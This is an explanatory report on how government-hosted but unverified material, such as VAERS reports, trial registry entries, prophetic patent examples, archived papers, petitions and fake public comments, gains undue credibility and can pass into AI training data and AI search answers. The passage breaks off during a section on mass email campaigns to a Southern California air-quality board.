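# How official-looking websites give fringe claims undue credibility in AI training data and AI search

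## How can a website lend credibility to a claim it never checked?

Government agencies and other public institutions publish many documents they did not write, such as petitions, public comments, patents and reports of drug side effects. For example, anyone may file a report with the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US database of health problems that followed a vaccination, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the report without establishing that it is accurate. The television host Tucker Carlson was citing these reports when he claimed that CDC data showed thousands of deaths after Covid-19 vaccination.

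Janet Freilich, a law professor at Fordham University, recounts the episode in *Government websites are loaded with misinformation*, a 2023 essay in Government Executive. She adds that some opponents of vaccination file reports so that they can later cite the CDC. She calls this laundering. In credibility laundering, a claim gains credibility from the website that carries it, while readers lose track of who actually made it. A careless journalist or a hurried reader can launder a claim without meaning to.

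AI systems now also learn from web pages and look them up to answer questions, and the software that selects those pages needs a way to estimate their reliability. Like a person in a hurry, it may use a credibility signal, a feature that stands in for reliability, such as a .gov address, a formal style or a large number of incoming links. A signal that is right on average can still be wrong about a particular text, so the software can end up selecting a fringe claim, one that the available evidence does not support and most relevant experts reject. Such a claim is not necessarily false, and agencies collect unproven reports partly because one of them may be the first sign of a real danger.

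### Host and author

The institution whose website hosts a text may not be its author. A federal health agency always hosts VAERS reports, but the author may be a patient, a relative, a doctor, a vaccine manufacturer or any member of the public, according to CDC guidance reproduced by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2023). The mix of authors can change while the web address stays the same. Manufacturers have typically filed most reports on other vaccines, but NewsGuard's *How a well-meaning U.S. government database fuels dangerous vaccine misinformation* found that the general public was the largest single source of Covid-19 vaccine reports in the first six months of the rollout.

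An institution can relate to a text on its site in four ways. In the simplest, the institution wrote the text itself, though that doesn't guarantee the text is accurate. Partnership for Public Service's *Government's historic role as trusted information source is under threat* points to the claim on covid.gov that the virus most likely came from a Chinese laboratory, a matter on which scientists are deeply divided, and to a CDC page that rejects the conclusion that vaccines do not cause autism. Agencies can also alter their own records without saying so. Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, describe public health datasets in which agencies had replaced "gender" with "sex", in one case leaving the log of changes empty. These are problems for anyone who treats a .gov address as a mark of quality, but they are not laundering, because a reader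 who attributes the claim to the government is right about who made it.

An agency may instead publish an outsider's text after a review that does not establish whether its claims are true. US patent examiners, for example, ask whether an application would credibly show a skilled researcher how to make and use the invention, but they do not require that anyone has made it. Freilich and Ouellette (2019), in *Science Fiction*, explain that applicants may include "prophetic examples", experiments that nobody has carried out, with predicted results, as long as they avoid the past tense. An estimated 17% of the examples in US chemistry and biology patents are prophetic, and almost a quarter of the patents in those fields contain at least one.

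Agencies often collect material from outsiders through a form or an inbox and publish it on their websites without any review of its accuracy. These government-hosted submissions include VAERS reports and the emissions figures that companies send to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

In the remaining case, an intruder places a page or file on an institution's site, for instance through an open upload form. The text then appears under the institution's web address, even though the institution never chose to publish it and may not know it is there.

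The distinction also applies outside government. An official-looking venue is any website or archive whose address, layout or name suggests institutional approval. Each one raises the same two questions of who wrote the text and what the host checked.

### Why trust might follow the host

Freilich's *Government Misinformation Platforms* (2024), an article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, makes the general argument, starting from the fact that federal agencies routinely collect information from private parties and release it without vetting it. Much of that information contains errors. Besides VAERS and the EPA figures, Freilich's examples include drug information that manufacturers write and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) posts without evaluating it.

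Freilich argues that scholars, policymakers and the public place more confidence in this material than it deserves because it comes from the government. As a mental shortcut, people who broadly trust the government assume that experts produced or at least reviewed whatever an agency publishes, so they do not ask who wrote it. Nicholson Price, who reviewed a draft of Freilich's article for Jotwell, describes the result as a gap between "trusted" and "trustworthy".

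Freilich goes further and argues that people extend this trust even to information only loosely connected to the government, and even when the agency expressly says it has not reviewed the text. For example, the CDC warns that VAERS reports may be incomplete, inaccurate, coincidental or unverifiable, and that the number of reports is not evidence that a vaccine caused anything, but news sites have publicised the numbers anyway. If Freilich is right, a disclaimer is weak protection, and policies that open up government data can spread misinformation as well as knowledge. Private companies that repackage the data make the problem worse. The agencies may also suffer, since people who find bad information on a government site may come to distrust the good information too. Freilich proposes ways to correct and repackage the data.

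Scientists clearly do misread patents, but the evidence does not show that the government's name is what misleads them. Freilich took 100 randomly selected patents that contained only prophetic examples and that a scientific article or book had cited for a specific point. In 99 of the 100 cases, the citing text did not make clear that the result was a prediction. One source, for example, cited such a patent for the statement that a chemical reaction "has been carried out". However, Freilich and Ouellette stress that prophetic examples imitate real experiments, down to the age of an imaginary patient, and that few scientists know the rule about tenses. The same text might therefore have misled the same scientists on a company's website.

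Three women went blind after a clinic injected stem cells from their abdominal fat into their eyes. According to KFF Health News' *Experimental Stem Cell Treatment Leaves Three Women Blind*, two of them believed they were taking part in a clinical trial because they had learned of the procedure on ClinicalTrials.gov. The National Library of Medicine runs this registry but does not review entries for safety or accuracy. The two women seem to have misplaced their trust in the listing, although the word "trials" in the registry's name may have misled them as much as the .gov ending. Two cases are too few to show how common this mistake is.

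The VAERS episode is weaker evidence than it looks. A commentator who says "CDC data" evidently expects the name to persuade people, but it would take an experiment to show whether it does, and whether the same numbers from an anonymous blog would have persuaded fewer.

Several experiments are relevant to this question, but their results conflict. *Source cues in online news* (Kang, Bae and colleagues, 2011) comes closest to testing the distinction between host and author. It showed 231 people a news story with two sources, the portal that displayed it and the organisation that supplied it, and varied the credibility of each source and how much the topic mattered to the reader. Involved readers weighed both sources, while uninvolved readers relied on the portal, the source immediately in front of them. Carrying a story from an untrustworthy source also made the portal itself less credible,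 which fits Freilich's worry about damage to the agencies.

That result supports the idea of a shortcut, but one that people use when they do not much care. Vaccari et al. (2025), in *Credibility as a double edged sword*, also summarise a long line of research as showing that most people find it hard to judge a message and often judge its source instead. Just mentioning a well-known institution can make an article more credible. In interviews for *How do patients with high cardiovascular risk evaluate online health information?*, some participants trusted a low-quality article because it named Harvard, Oxford and Cambridge, and one found another article more believable because it mentioned the FDA.

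Studies that changed only the label on a health page, however, have found little effect. In *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility*, Walther, Wang and Loh (2004) showed 156 adults a mock-up page about arthritis or depression. The text was always the same, but the address ended in .gov, .com, .org or .edu, and half of the pages carried advertisements. The results, on a trustworthiness scale from 5 to 35, were as follows.

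| Address ending | Without advertisements | With advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| .gov | 23.1 | 21.4 |
| .org | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| .com | 22.5 | 24.2 |
| .edu | 20.6 | 22.1 |

The .gov pages did fairly well but had no clear advantage over the others, possibly because people do not notice web addresses. Walther and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Eysenbach and Köhler watched people search for health information. The participants remembered which site an answer came from only 23% of the time.

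*The effect of source credibility on consumers' perceptions* (2006) reports a similar result from a larger sample. 519 people in an Ohio city each read one of six messages about preventing lung cancer. Three named a highly credible national organisation as their source, and the other three were identical except that they came from a generic web page. Readers rated the two versions about equally for trustworthiness, truthfulness and completeness.

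These null results limit Freilich's claim but do not refute it. Only 19 people saw each version of the .gov page, too few to detect a modest effect, and an address on a mock-up is a weak cue compared with a real agency's seal, layout and name. Both experiments also used ordinary health advice, which most readers would accept from anyone. A host's name may matter more when a claim is surprising, as fringe claims usually are. Given the present evidence, it is reasonable to believe that hosts lend credibility to some readers in some conditions, chiefly when readers are inattentive and the institution's name is prominent, but not to assume that a .gov address persuades by itself. Good anecdotes support the claim that trust survives a disclaimer, but none of the cases above compares the same text with and without one.

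### From a web page to an AI answer

Freilich's essay in *Government Executive* applies the argument to AI. It cites a *Washington Post* analysis that found patents were the top source in C4, a large collection of web text that Google built and that developers have used to train many models. Freilich grants that patents are probably more reliable than an anonymous message board, but argues that nobody should mistake them, or other material that governments host, for checked fact.

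Text from a website goes through a few standard stages before it reaches an AI system's answer. In crawling, a program follows links from page to page and saves copies of what it finds. In filtering, the builders of a dataset use rules or trained classifiers to choose which copies to keep. In pretraining, a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, processes the remaining text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each piece of a word from the text before it. The finished model can reproduce facts and phrases from its training text, but it has no index of the pages they came from.

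In retrieval, a search system fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from, so a page can shape an answer even if it was in no training dataset. In the last stage, citation, the system attaches links to the pages it presents as its sources. A link shows the host's address but doesn't necessarily show the author.

An AI answer therefore adds another layer between the reader and the author. Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccine deaths sees the chatbot's answer first, then perhaps a link to a CDC address, and must click it to see the form that a stranger filled in. If readers of AI answers behave like the uninvolved readers in the experiment by Kang and colleagues, many will look no further than the chatbot's answer. That experiment studied news portals, though, and chatbots may differ.

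A government-hosted submission can mislead someone this way only if its text first enters a training dataset or a search index. Many official records never do, because they appear only after a visitor fills in a search form, which a crawler does not complete. Text collected for training must then pass the dataset's filters, and a petition in fluent, formal prose may do so more easily than a table of symptoms. In AI search, the page must rank high enough in the results to reach the model.

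Next, a model must learn or retrieve the claim. A single document among billions may leave almost no trace after pretraining, but retrieval can bring up that document whenever a question matches it closely. The model must then state the claim as fact, even though its training text may contain far more material against it, and the reader must believe it. These conditions are not independent. An official address could help a text get admitted, rank well and convince the reader, so the chance of meeting all the conditions may be higher than it looks when each is considered alone.

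Finally, the information about who made the claim has to be lost before the claim reaches the reader. This can happen early, when the software that extracts text from a page drops the banner with the disclaimer, or late, when the model condenses a paragraph into a sentence. "Someone reported a death to VAERS after a vaccination, and nobody has verified the report" is accurate even if the vaccine had nothing to do with the death. "CDC data show that the vaccine caused a death" leaves out that the claim came from an unverified report and adds that the vaccine was the cause.

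## Which official databases publish unverified reports, and how have they been misused?

Four US government collections can make outsiders' claims look official: VAERS, the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov, the patent record and PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. They differ considerably in how much anyone checks the claims before publication and in the kind of mistake readers are likely to make.

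### VAERS

The CDC and the FDA run VAERS as an early-warning system. The law requires doctors and vaccine manufacturers to report certain events, and anyone else may report any concern. The agencies accept every report, whether or not the vaccine seems a likely cause. Paul Offit, a vaccine researcher, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that someone had filed a report that a vaccine had turned a person into the Incredible Hulk.

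Staff do some checking, such as asking for health records when a report describes a death, a hospital stay or another serious event. According to CDC's *About The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, they may also review reports that look fabricated before adding them to the database, and knowingly filing a false report is a federal crime. But the government does not publish the medical records and corrections that staff gather later, so the public sees a rougher version of the data than the agencies use.

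The same page serves as the disclaimer, and visitors must click "I Agree" before they can search. The CDC warns that the number of reports cannot show that a vaccine caused a problem, and is not evidence of how common or severe the problem is, or even that it exists. VAERS therefore has both of the existing remedies that Freilich considers incomplete, a prominent warning and a criminal penalty for lying.

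The number of entries can also change for reasons unrelated to health. Until May 2025, the public files held only the first report about each patient, vaccine and dose. They now include later reports about the same event, according to a second page with almost the same title, CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*. This change added reports without adding events. The disclaimer on the search page contradicts the second page because it still describes the older arrangement.

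VAERS can work very well for its real purpose. The physician Jake Scott compares it to a smoke detector in *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, a 2026 opinion piece for CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. In July 1999 the CDC published 15 VAERS reports of infants who had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction, after receiving RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine. The agency said the reports suggested a link but did not establish one, and it recommended postponing further doses. Studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants then confirmed the risk, and the vaccine came off the market.

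### Why a count of reports is not a count of harms

On 5 May 2021 Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had "apparently died after getting the COVID vaccine" in the United States since late December, or roughly 30 people a day, and that the true number was almost certainly higher. In *Tucker Carlson's misleading claim about deaths after COVID-19 vaccine*, PolitiFact's check of the broadcast, McCarthy (2021) points out that about 8,000 Americans die every day from all causes and that nearly 150 million had received at least one dose by the day Carlson spoke.

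Suppose the vaccine had no effect on anyone's health, and that vaccinated people died at the same rate as the whole population of about 330 million. The expected number of deaths among them would then be:

- in one day: 8,000 × (150 million ÷ 330 million) ≈ 3,600
- in the week after a first dose: 3,600 × 7 ≈ 25,000

In a group of this size, more people would therefore die on an ordinary day than Carlson reported for four months. About 25,000 would die within a week of their first dose by coincidence, and each death could be reported to VAERS.

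This calculation is rough because many early doses went to old people, which pushes the expected number up, while people who were already dying may have skipped vaccination, which pushes it down. It also does not prove that the vaccine was harmless. If a vaccine killed one person in a million, there would be 150 deaths among 150 million people, and nobody could pick them out from 25,000 coincidental ones by looking at the total, so the total is not good evidence for either side.

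Investigators can more easily detect a vaccine's side effect when it is unusual. An elderly person's heart attack is unremarkable, but blood clots combined with a low platelet count are so rare that a handful of cases stands out. By 16 April 2021, there had been six such cases in the United States after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, one of them fatal, according to Full Fact's *Covid-19 vaccines haven’t caused 3,362 deaths in America* (2021). Those six reports were more informative than thousands of reports of deaths of all kinds. Regulators briefly paused the vaccine, and the CDC later judged that it had plausibly caused the clots and some deaths.

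Early data also show that the number of death reports depends strongly on who gets vaccinated. *Mortality Rate and Characteristics of Deaths Following COVID-19 Vaccination* counted 55 VAERS death reports among the first 6.7 million people vaccinated in the United States. Of these, 37 concerned residents of long-term care facilities, where there were 53 reported deaths per million people vaccinated, compared with about 3 per million everywhere else. Care home residents are much older and frailer than other people, and 22 of the 37 were at least 85. The paper labels its figures the "mortality rate" of vaccination, which invites the misreading that the CDC warns against.

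Researchers need a comparison to find out whether vaccination raises the risk of death. The French study *COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination and 4-Year All-Cause Mortality* looked at adults aged 18 to 59 and found 29% fewer deaths in the six months after a dose than in the control periods. Part of that difference must come from who got vaccinated and when, because deaths from external causes such as accidents, which vaccines don't prevent, were 37% lower after the first dose. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a large hidden death toll from vaccination in that age group.

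### How reports became an official death toll

Carlson originally used the phrase "died after", which does not claim that the vaccines caused the deaths. The next day the podcaster Charlie Kirk repeated the number "according to the official website of the government", as documented by Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media. Full Fact then found an Instagram post that claimed, without citing a source, that the vaccines had killed 3,362 people. By 10 June Carlson was also attributing the deaths to vaccination. In a transcript published in Media Matters' *Tucker Carlson lies about COVID-19 vaccine data*, he recalled quoting "the administration's own reporting system" as showing a massive increase in deaths "from this vaccine".

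The CDC had reviewed the death reports filed up to 3 May, using death certificates, autopsies and medical records where available, and had not established that the vaccines caused any of the deaths. People who repeated the number as government data left out the CDC's assessment.

Some doctors and researchers think the agencies dismiss these reports too easily. *Curing the pandemic of misinformation on COVID-19 mRNA vaccines*, for example, cites reports in VAERS of over 24,000 deaths after Covid-19 vaccination by March 2022, compared with fewer than 300 a year before 2020, when Americans already received 150 to 200 million vaccinations annually. Almost a third of the deaths occurred within 48 hours of the injection. In a sample of 250 early deaths, hospitals and physicians had filed the vast majority of the reports, which seems to answer the complaint that anyone can file one. The paper calls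 it perverse to criticise VAERS as unreliable only now, when the system does not seem to have changed.

But the reporting rules had changed. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback points out that the emergency authorisation of the Covid-19 vaccines required health workers to report every death after vaccination, even if nothing suggested that the vaccine was involved. This would produce many more reports from physicians without any increase in harm. The vaccines also went first to older people, whereas many routine vaccinations go to children. People are more likely to connect a vaccine with a death the next day than with one two months later, so reports will cluster soon after the injection whatever the cause. None of this shows that the reports were worthless. The physicians who filed them were presumably telling the truth about their patients' deaths, but their reports did not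 establish the cause.

In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine centre, told staff in a memo that Covid-19 vaccines had killed at least 10 of the 96 children whose deaths appeared in VAERS. KFF's *FDA Memo Linking COVID Vaccines to Child Deaths May Boost Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the memo offered no additional evidence and that 12 former FDA commissioners criticised it. The FDA's own scientists completed a review of the 96 cases a week later, and CIDRAP's opinion piece *Manufacturing a scandal* lists their conclusions.

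| Did the vaccine cause the death? | Cases |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0 |
| Probable | 2 |
| Possible | 5 |
| Unlikely | 62 |
| Could not be assessed | 27 |

The trade publication BioSpace reported seven possible and two probable cases instead, but the figures in the table add up to 96. The reviewers called a case "probable" when another explanation was unlikely but they could not rule one out. In one such case, a seven-year-old boy died two weeks after his first dose. An autopsy found myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that these vaccines can in rare cases cause, and laboratory tests found no virus that would explain it.

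According to the review, vaccination may well have killed a few children, and the scientists recommended the FDA's most prominent type of warning on the label. They did not confirm ten deaths or weigh the vaccines' risks against their benefits. To reach these conclusions, they needed medical records, pathology and a cardiologist's opinion on every cardiac case. Senator Ron Johnson, who released the review, nevertheless argued that "the raw number of reports" should have been enough to raise the alarm.

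Prasad, a senior official, did make the claim in his memo, so the memo is not credibility laundering in the strict sense. But it does make attribution harder, because "The FDA linked ten deaths to the vaccine" could now refer to reports from the public, one official's memo, or a staff review with a different conclusion.

Future VAERS counts may be even harder to interpret. In October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to pay doctors for reporting suspected vaccine injuries to VAERS, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. Scott welcomes easier reporting but warns that paying doctors will raise the number of recorded injuries even if no more people are injured.

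Other people inflate the count by multiplying it to correct for underreporting. *Children's Health Defense Is Spreading Another Myth About MMR Vaccine Deaths* (vaxopedia.org, 2026) describes how an anti-vaccine organisation took the roughly 6.4 deaths reported each year after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and multiplied by 100 to get 640, on the grounds that only 1% of adverse reactions reach VAERS. But the 1% estimate covers reactions in general, and a doctor who doesn't report a sore arm may still report a child's death. The calculation also assumes that the vaccine caused all of the reported deaths.

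### ClinicalTrials.gov

Anyone who runs a clinical study can describe it on ClinicalTrials.gov, and US law requires many sponsors to do so. The registry helps patients find experimental treatments. It also helps researchers notice when a company has finished a trial but never published the results, which is a good reason to let sponsors register studies without a long approval process.

The FDA reviews the safety of many studies before they appear on ClinicalTrials.gov, but not all of them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose library runs the site, does not review the rest. The site carries a warning that a listing does not mean the government has evaluated the study. Freilich's essay in Government Executive describes how companies selling unapproved treatments used this lack of review to make their procedures look more legitimate. A clinic could register its product as a study,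 and the entry would appear beside those of university hospitals, with the same headings for purpose, sponsor and eligible patients.

The three women blinded by stem-cell injections had macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys central vision. The clinic charged each of them $5,000 and injected both eyes on the same day. Either fact might have alerted a specialist, because genuine trials seldom charge patients for an experimental treatment, and a cautious researcher would treat one eye first in case something went wrong. A patient who believes a government body has already reviewed the study has less reason to ask about the fee or the plan to treat both eyes at once.

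To create that belief, the clinic only had to fill in a form truthfully enough to get a listing. It did not need to falsify any government statement. The two patients found the entry themselves, drew the wrong conclusion from it, and acted on it, whereas in the VAERS cases a broadcaster or an activist presented the database's reports to the public.

### Patents

Patents receive more official scrutiny than anything else in this group, which makes them easy to misjudge. Anyone can apply, and a government examiner then studies the application, often for years. The examiner mainly checks whether the invention is new, whether it would have been obvious to a specialist, and whether the application explains it well enough for a specialist to make and use it. Examiners have no laboratory to repeat experiments, and they generally accept an applicant's factual statements unless they see a reason to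 doubt them.

This suits the purpose of a patent, which gives an inventor a temporary legal right in exchange for publishing the idea. But a granted patent shows that the applicant met the legal tests, not that the invention works as the applicant hopes, and its front page has no notice explaining this.

The US patent office kept granting patents to the blood-testing company Theranos even after its claims about its technology were widely known to be false, as Freilich recounts in Government Executive. The company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, had attracted investors by claiming that its machines could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding them. A patent may cover the design of a cartridge or a sensor without showing that the test is accurate, so a reader who takes a patent as a sign that a technology works can be misled.

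Prophetic examples are a subtler problem because only the verb tense distinguishes these predicted results from real ones. An applicant who writes "the compound was given to ten mice and their tumours shrank" is reporting a result, but "the compound is given to ten mice and their tumours shrink" may be a prediction. Anyone who summarises the second sentence in the past tense, as people normally do when describing research, unintentionally turns the prediction into a finding. Freilich's sample of citing works suggests that scientists do this routinely.

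In the Jotwell review, Price also notes that when a journal retracts a paper because its experiments were badly wrong, the patent office seems unconcerned about patents based on the same experiments. Those patents stay on a government website without the retraction notice that the paper carries. Patents are a large source of training text for language models, so uncorrected examples reach well beyond the specialists who might know the rule about tenses.

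### PubMed Central

PubMed Central is a free library of biomedical papers run by the National Library of Medicine, which is part of the NIH. Journals deposit their articles, and researchers with NIH funding must deposit theirs. The library assesses journals before admitting them but relies on the journals' own editors and reviewers to check individual papers. A banner on the article pages states that inclusion does not imply that the NIH endorses or agrees with the contents.

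An archive like this will contain papers that disagree, so someone looking for a .gov link could find one to support either side of the argument. This one includes the French mortality study, the paper that defends the VAERS death counts, and *Toxicological Vulnerabilities and Emerging Safety Signals in Modified mRNA Vaccine Technology*, a 2026 review that describes about 22,803 VAERS reports as "vaccine-associated deaths" linked to Covid-19 vaccines. The review's total is for May 2025, yet it is lower than the figure of over 24,000 that the other paper gave for March 2022, perhaps because only one of them included reports from abroad.

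Unverified reports can gain credibility as they move from a database into a journal, an archive and a government hearing. In 2021 the journal *Toxicology Reports* published an analysis by Neil Miller, who writes books critical of vaccines, that used VAERS reports from 1990 to 2019 to connect vaccination with sudden infant death. PubMed Central archived the paper. The lawyer Aaron Siri later cited it before a federal vaccine panel while arguing for changes to the childhood vaccine schedule, according to Techdirt's *RFK Jr. Insists Scientific Journal Explain Retraction Of Anti-Vaxx Article He Liked* (2026).

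The publisher, Elsevier, eventually removed the paper because its method did not support its conclusions. One problem was that reports are expected to cluster soon after an injection, whether or not the injection caused the event. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then wrote to the journal's editor in June 2026 to demand an explanation. Miller disputes the grounds for removal.

PubMed Central deserves little of the blame for this. The journal had accepted the paper before the archive received it, and nobody in Techdirt's account calls the paper an NIH study. Siri could have cited the journal's own website with the same effect.

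In 2021, people online shared a paper arguing that face masks do not stop Covid-19 and harm the people who wear them, and described it as a Stanford study released by a branch of the NIH. The paper had been published in *Medical Hypotheses*, a journal for speculative ideas, and the NIH had only kept a copy in its archive, PubMed Central. But a link to that archive made the description look plausible. Stanford said that the author did not work there, and the journal retracted the paper.

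### Was it the address, the format or the agency's name?

VAERS figures gained credibility mostly from the database's name. Carlson's viewers heard the numbers on television, so they never saw a web address or the disclaimer behind the "I Agree" button. Kirk did mention a government website, but he did so to suggest that the government stood behind the number. The format also helped, because an exact total such as 3,362 makes unconfirmed reports look like a statistic, and the total is much easier to fit into a sentence than the CDC's warnings about it.

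The format probably mattered most for patents, since a reader can mistake a prophetic (hypothetical) example for a real experiment without thinking about the government.

ClinicalTrials.gov is the hardest case in which to tell what persuaded people, because the patients saw the address, the registry's layout and the NIH's name all at once. For PubMed Central, the mask paper suggests that the name persuaded people, although Stanford's name appeared alongside it and may have impressed more of them. The paper also looked like ordinary science, with an abstract and a list of references, as it would have on any website.

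None of the four cases gives good evidence that a .gov address persuades people by itself. This is consistent with the weak results Walther and colleagues got when they changed only the address of a health page. The address did give people something to link to when they wanted to use the agency's name.

The three signals also differ in whether they survive copying. The address is lost when the material moves to another site, and the disclaimer is often lost with it. The agency's name remains if the person copying chooses to keep it, as with "CDC data" on television. The format remains regardless, so a prophetic example on a commercial patent site still reads like a laboratory report.

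## How have petition sites and public-comment systems been abused?

Governments also publish opinions they invite from the public, such as petitions and comments on proposed rules. People have abused these systems through false content (untrue claims), false identity (submitting text in the name of someone who did not write or approve it), and false volume (inflating the apparent number of supporters or submissions). Each can occur without the others. For example, a company can send an accurate comment under a stolen name, and thousands of real people can sign a petition based on a myth.

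### Petition sites

Only British citizens and UK residents can start a petition on the UK Parliament's website, according to Parliament's *How petitions work*. Five people must support the petition before staff check and publish it. At 10,000 signatures the government has to respond, and at 100,000 a committee of MPs considers the petition for a debate, which it almost always gets.

Most of UK Parliament's checks on petitions concern the request. Staff reject a petition if it repeats an open one, does not ask for a clear action, or asks for something outside the powers of the government and Parliament. *Standards for petitions* also excludes "false or unproven statements", but a petitioner can get around this rule by implying a claim without stating it. For example, a request that ministers stop aircraft from spraying chemicals to control the weather assumes that such spraying takes place.

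According to UK Parliament's *What if a constituent's e-petition has been rejected?*, Parliament rejects about three quarters of petitions, most often because they duplicate an existing one. It still publishes the text of rejected petitions unless they are defamatory, false or unproven, offensive, jokes, or unsuitable for a few other reasons. The site may therefore hold more rejected petitions than accepted ones.

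One rejected petition on the UK Parliament's website complains that the government can modify and reject petitions. In a note below it, Parliament explains that House of Commons staff do all the checking and the government has no role. Staff rejected the petition for being unclear, not for being false, so the mistaken claim is still online beside its correction. A person will probably read both, but software that copied only the petition would miss the correction.

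The Obama White House ran a similar site, We the People, from September 2011 to December 2016, and opened it to far more people. Anyone aged 13 or over could start a petition of up to 800 characters, whether or not they lived in the United States. Pew Research Center's *‘We the People’* (2016) reports that the site had more than 28 million registered users by November 2016, of whom 12.5 million had verified their email addresses. The White House warned at launch that it could remove a petition if someone created multiple accounts to add fake signatures.

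A petition on the White House's We the People site needed 150 signatures within 30 days to be searchable on the site. It originally needed 5,000 for an official response, but the White House raised this to 25,000 within two weeks and to 100,000 in January 2013. The site's *About We the People* page prohibited "defamatory or fraudulent statements" but promised that moderators would not remove any petition because of its viewpoint. Someone who sincerely believed a false claim could probably have included it in a petition without breaking these rules. The page says in one place that unsuccessful petitions remained available to anyone with the direct link, and in another that the White House removed them.

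One popular petition asked the president to "officially recognize" Sasquatch as an indigenous species and protect it by law. Digital Trends' *White House raises threshold for online petitions to fend off Internet trolls* mentions it as a viral petition, not as White House policy. There is much less evidence that petitions have gained credibility from their official hosts than that VAERS reports have, perhaps because most people know that anyone can start a petition.

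Government responses to petitions add to the confusion because they are official text, whether they reject a petition's claims or accept its request. For example, the White House had no official position on conversion therapy for minors until it responded to a petition by calling for an end to the practice. When any petition reaches the threshold and gets a response or debate, someone could accurately write that "the White House has responded to a petition on Sasquatch" or that "Parliament will debate" a fringe claim, and leave readers to assume that officials took the claim seriously.

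Private petition sites lack this official connection. Change.org, perhaps the best known, claimed more than 150 million users in 2016, but the British government does not have to respond to its petitions, and Parliament's petitions committee will not consider them. A petition there may have the same wording and as many signatures as one on Parliament's site, but its author has no official web address to cite. Software that treated a parliament.uk address as a sign of credibility would rate the two copies differently, even if the same person wrote both.

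### Written evidence to Parliament

When a committee of MPs holds an inquiry, it usually invites written evidence from anyone who wants to contribute. Universities, charities, companies and private individuals all send submissions. The committee can refuse a submission, but it does not check every claim in the ones it accepts, and it normally publishes them on Parliament's website. At the end of the inquiry, it publishes its own report, which its members have agreed.

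The submissions and the report share an official address and a formal style, so people can easily call a submission "a parliamentary report", by mistake or on purpose. This would be the same error as calling the face-mask paper an NIH study. A submission normally names its author at the top, so anyone who opens the document can discover the mistake, but someone who finds only a quoted paragraph in a search result may not see the name.

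The petitions committee sometimes invites people who start petitions to give evidence to a select committee. The same person's claim could then appear twice on Parliament's website, and a reader might mistake the two documents for independent support.

### Comments on proposed rules

US federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed regulation and let the public comment before they make it final. Most collect the comments through a shared website, Regulations.gov. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The law focuses on the substance of the arguments, so one engineer who finds a mistake in a rule can matter more than 10,000 people who dislike it. But a high count attracts press coverage and suggests public support,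 so organisations have a reason to inflate it.

A mass campaign is not necessarily abusive. Many people have strong opinions about a rule but no time to write a letter, and a form letter lets them take part. *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E‐Rulemaking* (Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) uses "mass commenting" for large numbers of nearly identical comments that an organisation has coordinated, and reserves "opinion spamming" for cases where the source or purpose of the comments is hidden.

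### The net-neutrality comments

The largest known case concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all content equally. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal rules that stopped providers from blocking or slowing websites, and it received more than 22 million comments. In 2021 the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, lists where they came from:

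- More than 8.5 million came from a campaign for repeal that the broadband industry funded.
- More than 7.7 million came from a 19-year-old in California who supported net neutrality.
- More than 1.6 million also supported net neutrality, but investigators did not identify who sent them.

Fraud occurred on both sides, and one teenager produced almost as many comments as the industry's $4.2 million campaign. The industry paid "lead generators", companies that collect and sell people's contact details, which were supposed to find real people who would agree to have comments submitted in their names.

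According to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*, nearly 80% of the campaign's comments were supposed to come from people who had given their details in return for a reward, such as discounted children's films. A request to join the campaign would appear next to the offer, and advertisements on other websites would recruit the remaining commenters.

Companies have fabricated people's consent to public comments submitted in their names. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes an advertising company that claimed to have recruited more than 1.5 million people. But it had copied the details of about 1.4 million of them from a stolen database, online since 2016, and taken most of the others from a list it had supplied for an earlier FCC proceeding. Another fake comment used the name of a man who had died seven years earlier.

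Three of the lead generators agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million and change how they worked. They had also taken part in more than 100 other advocacy campaigns. The Attorney General criticised the broadband companies but found no evidence that they knew directly about the fraud, and did not find that they broke New York law. The companies' campaign had the stated aim of giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The FCC repealed the rules, although it had proposed to do so before the comments arrived.

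The fake comments misrepresented who had written them and how many people held each opinion. They were mostly arguments for or against a policy, and attaching a stolen name to an argument does not make it wrong.

Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of nearly 12,000 comments that supported a proposed rule on retirement savings. The comments used five templates, and some carried the names of dead people. Bloomberg tried to contact dozens of the people named, and in five cases the person or a relative said that the person had not sent the comment. These cases show that some of the comments were fraudulent, but not how many were.

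### The Southern California emails

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against two rules on gas heating. The rules would have charged manufacturers a fee on each new gas furnace or water heater and set rising sales targets for electric heat pumps. Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan, while an agenda item usually draws only a handful of comments.

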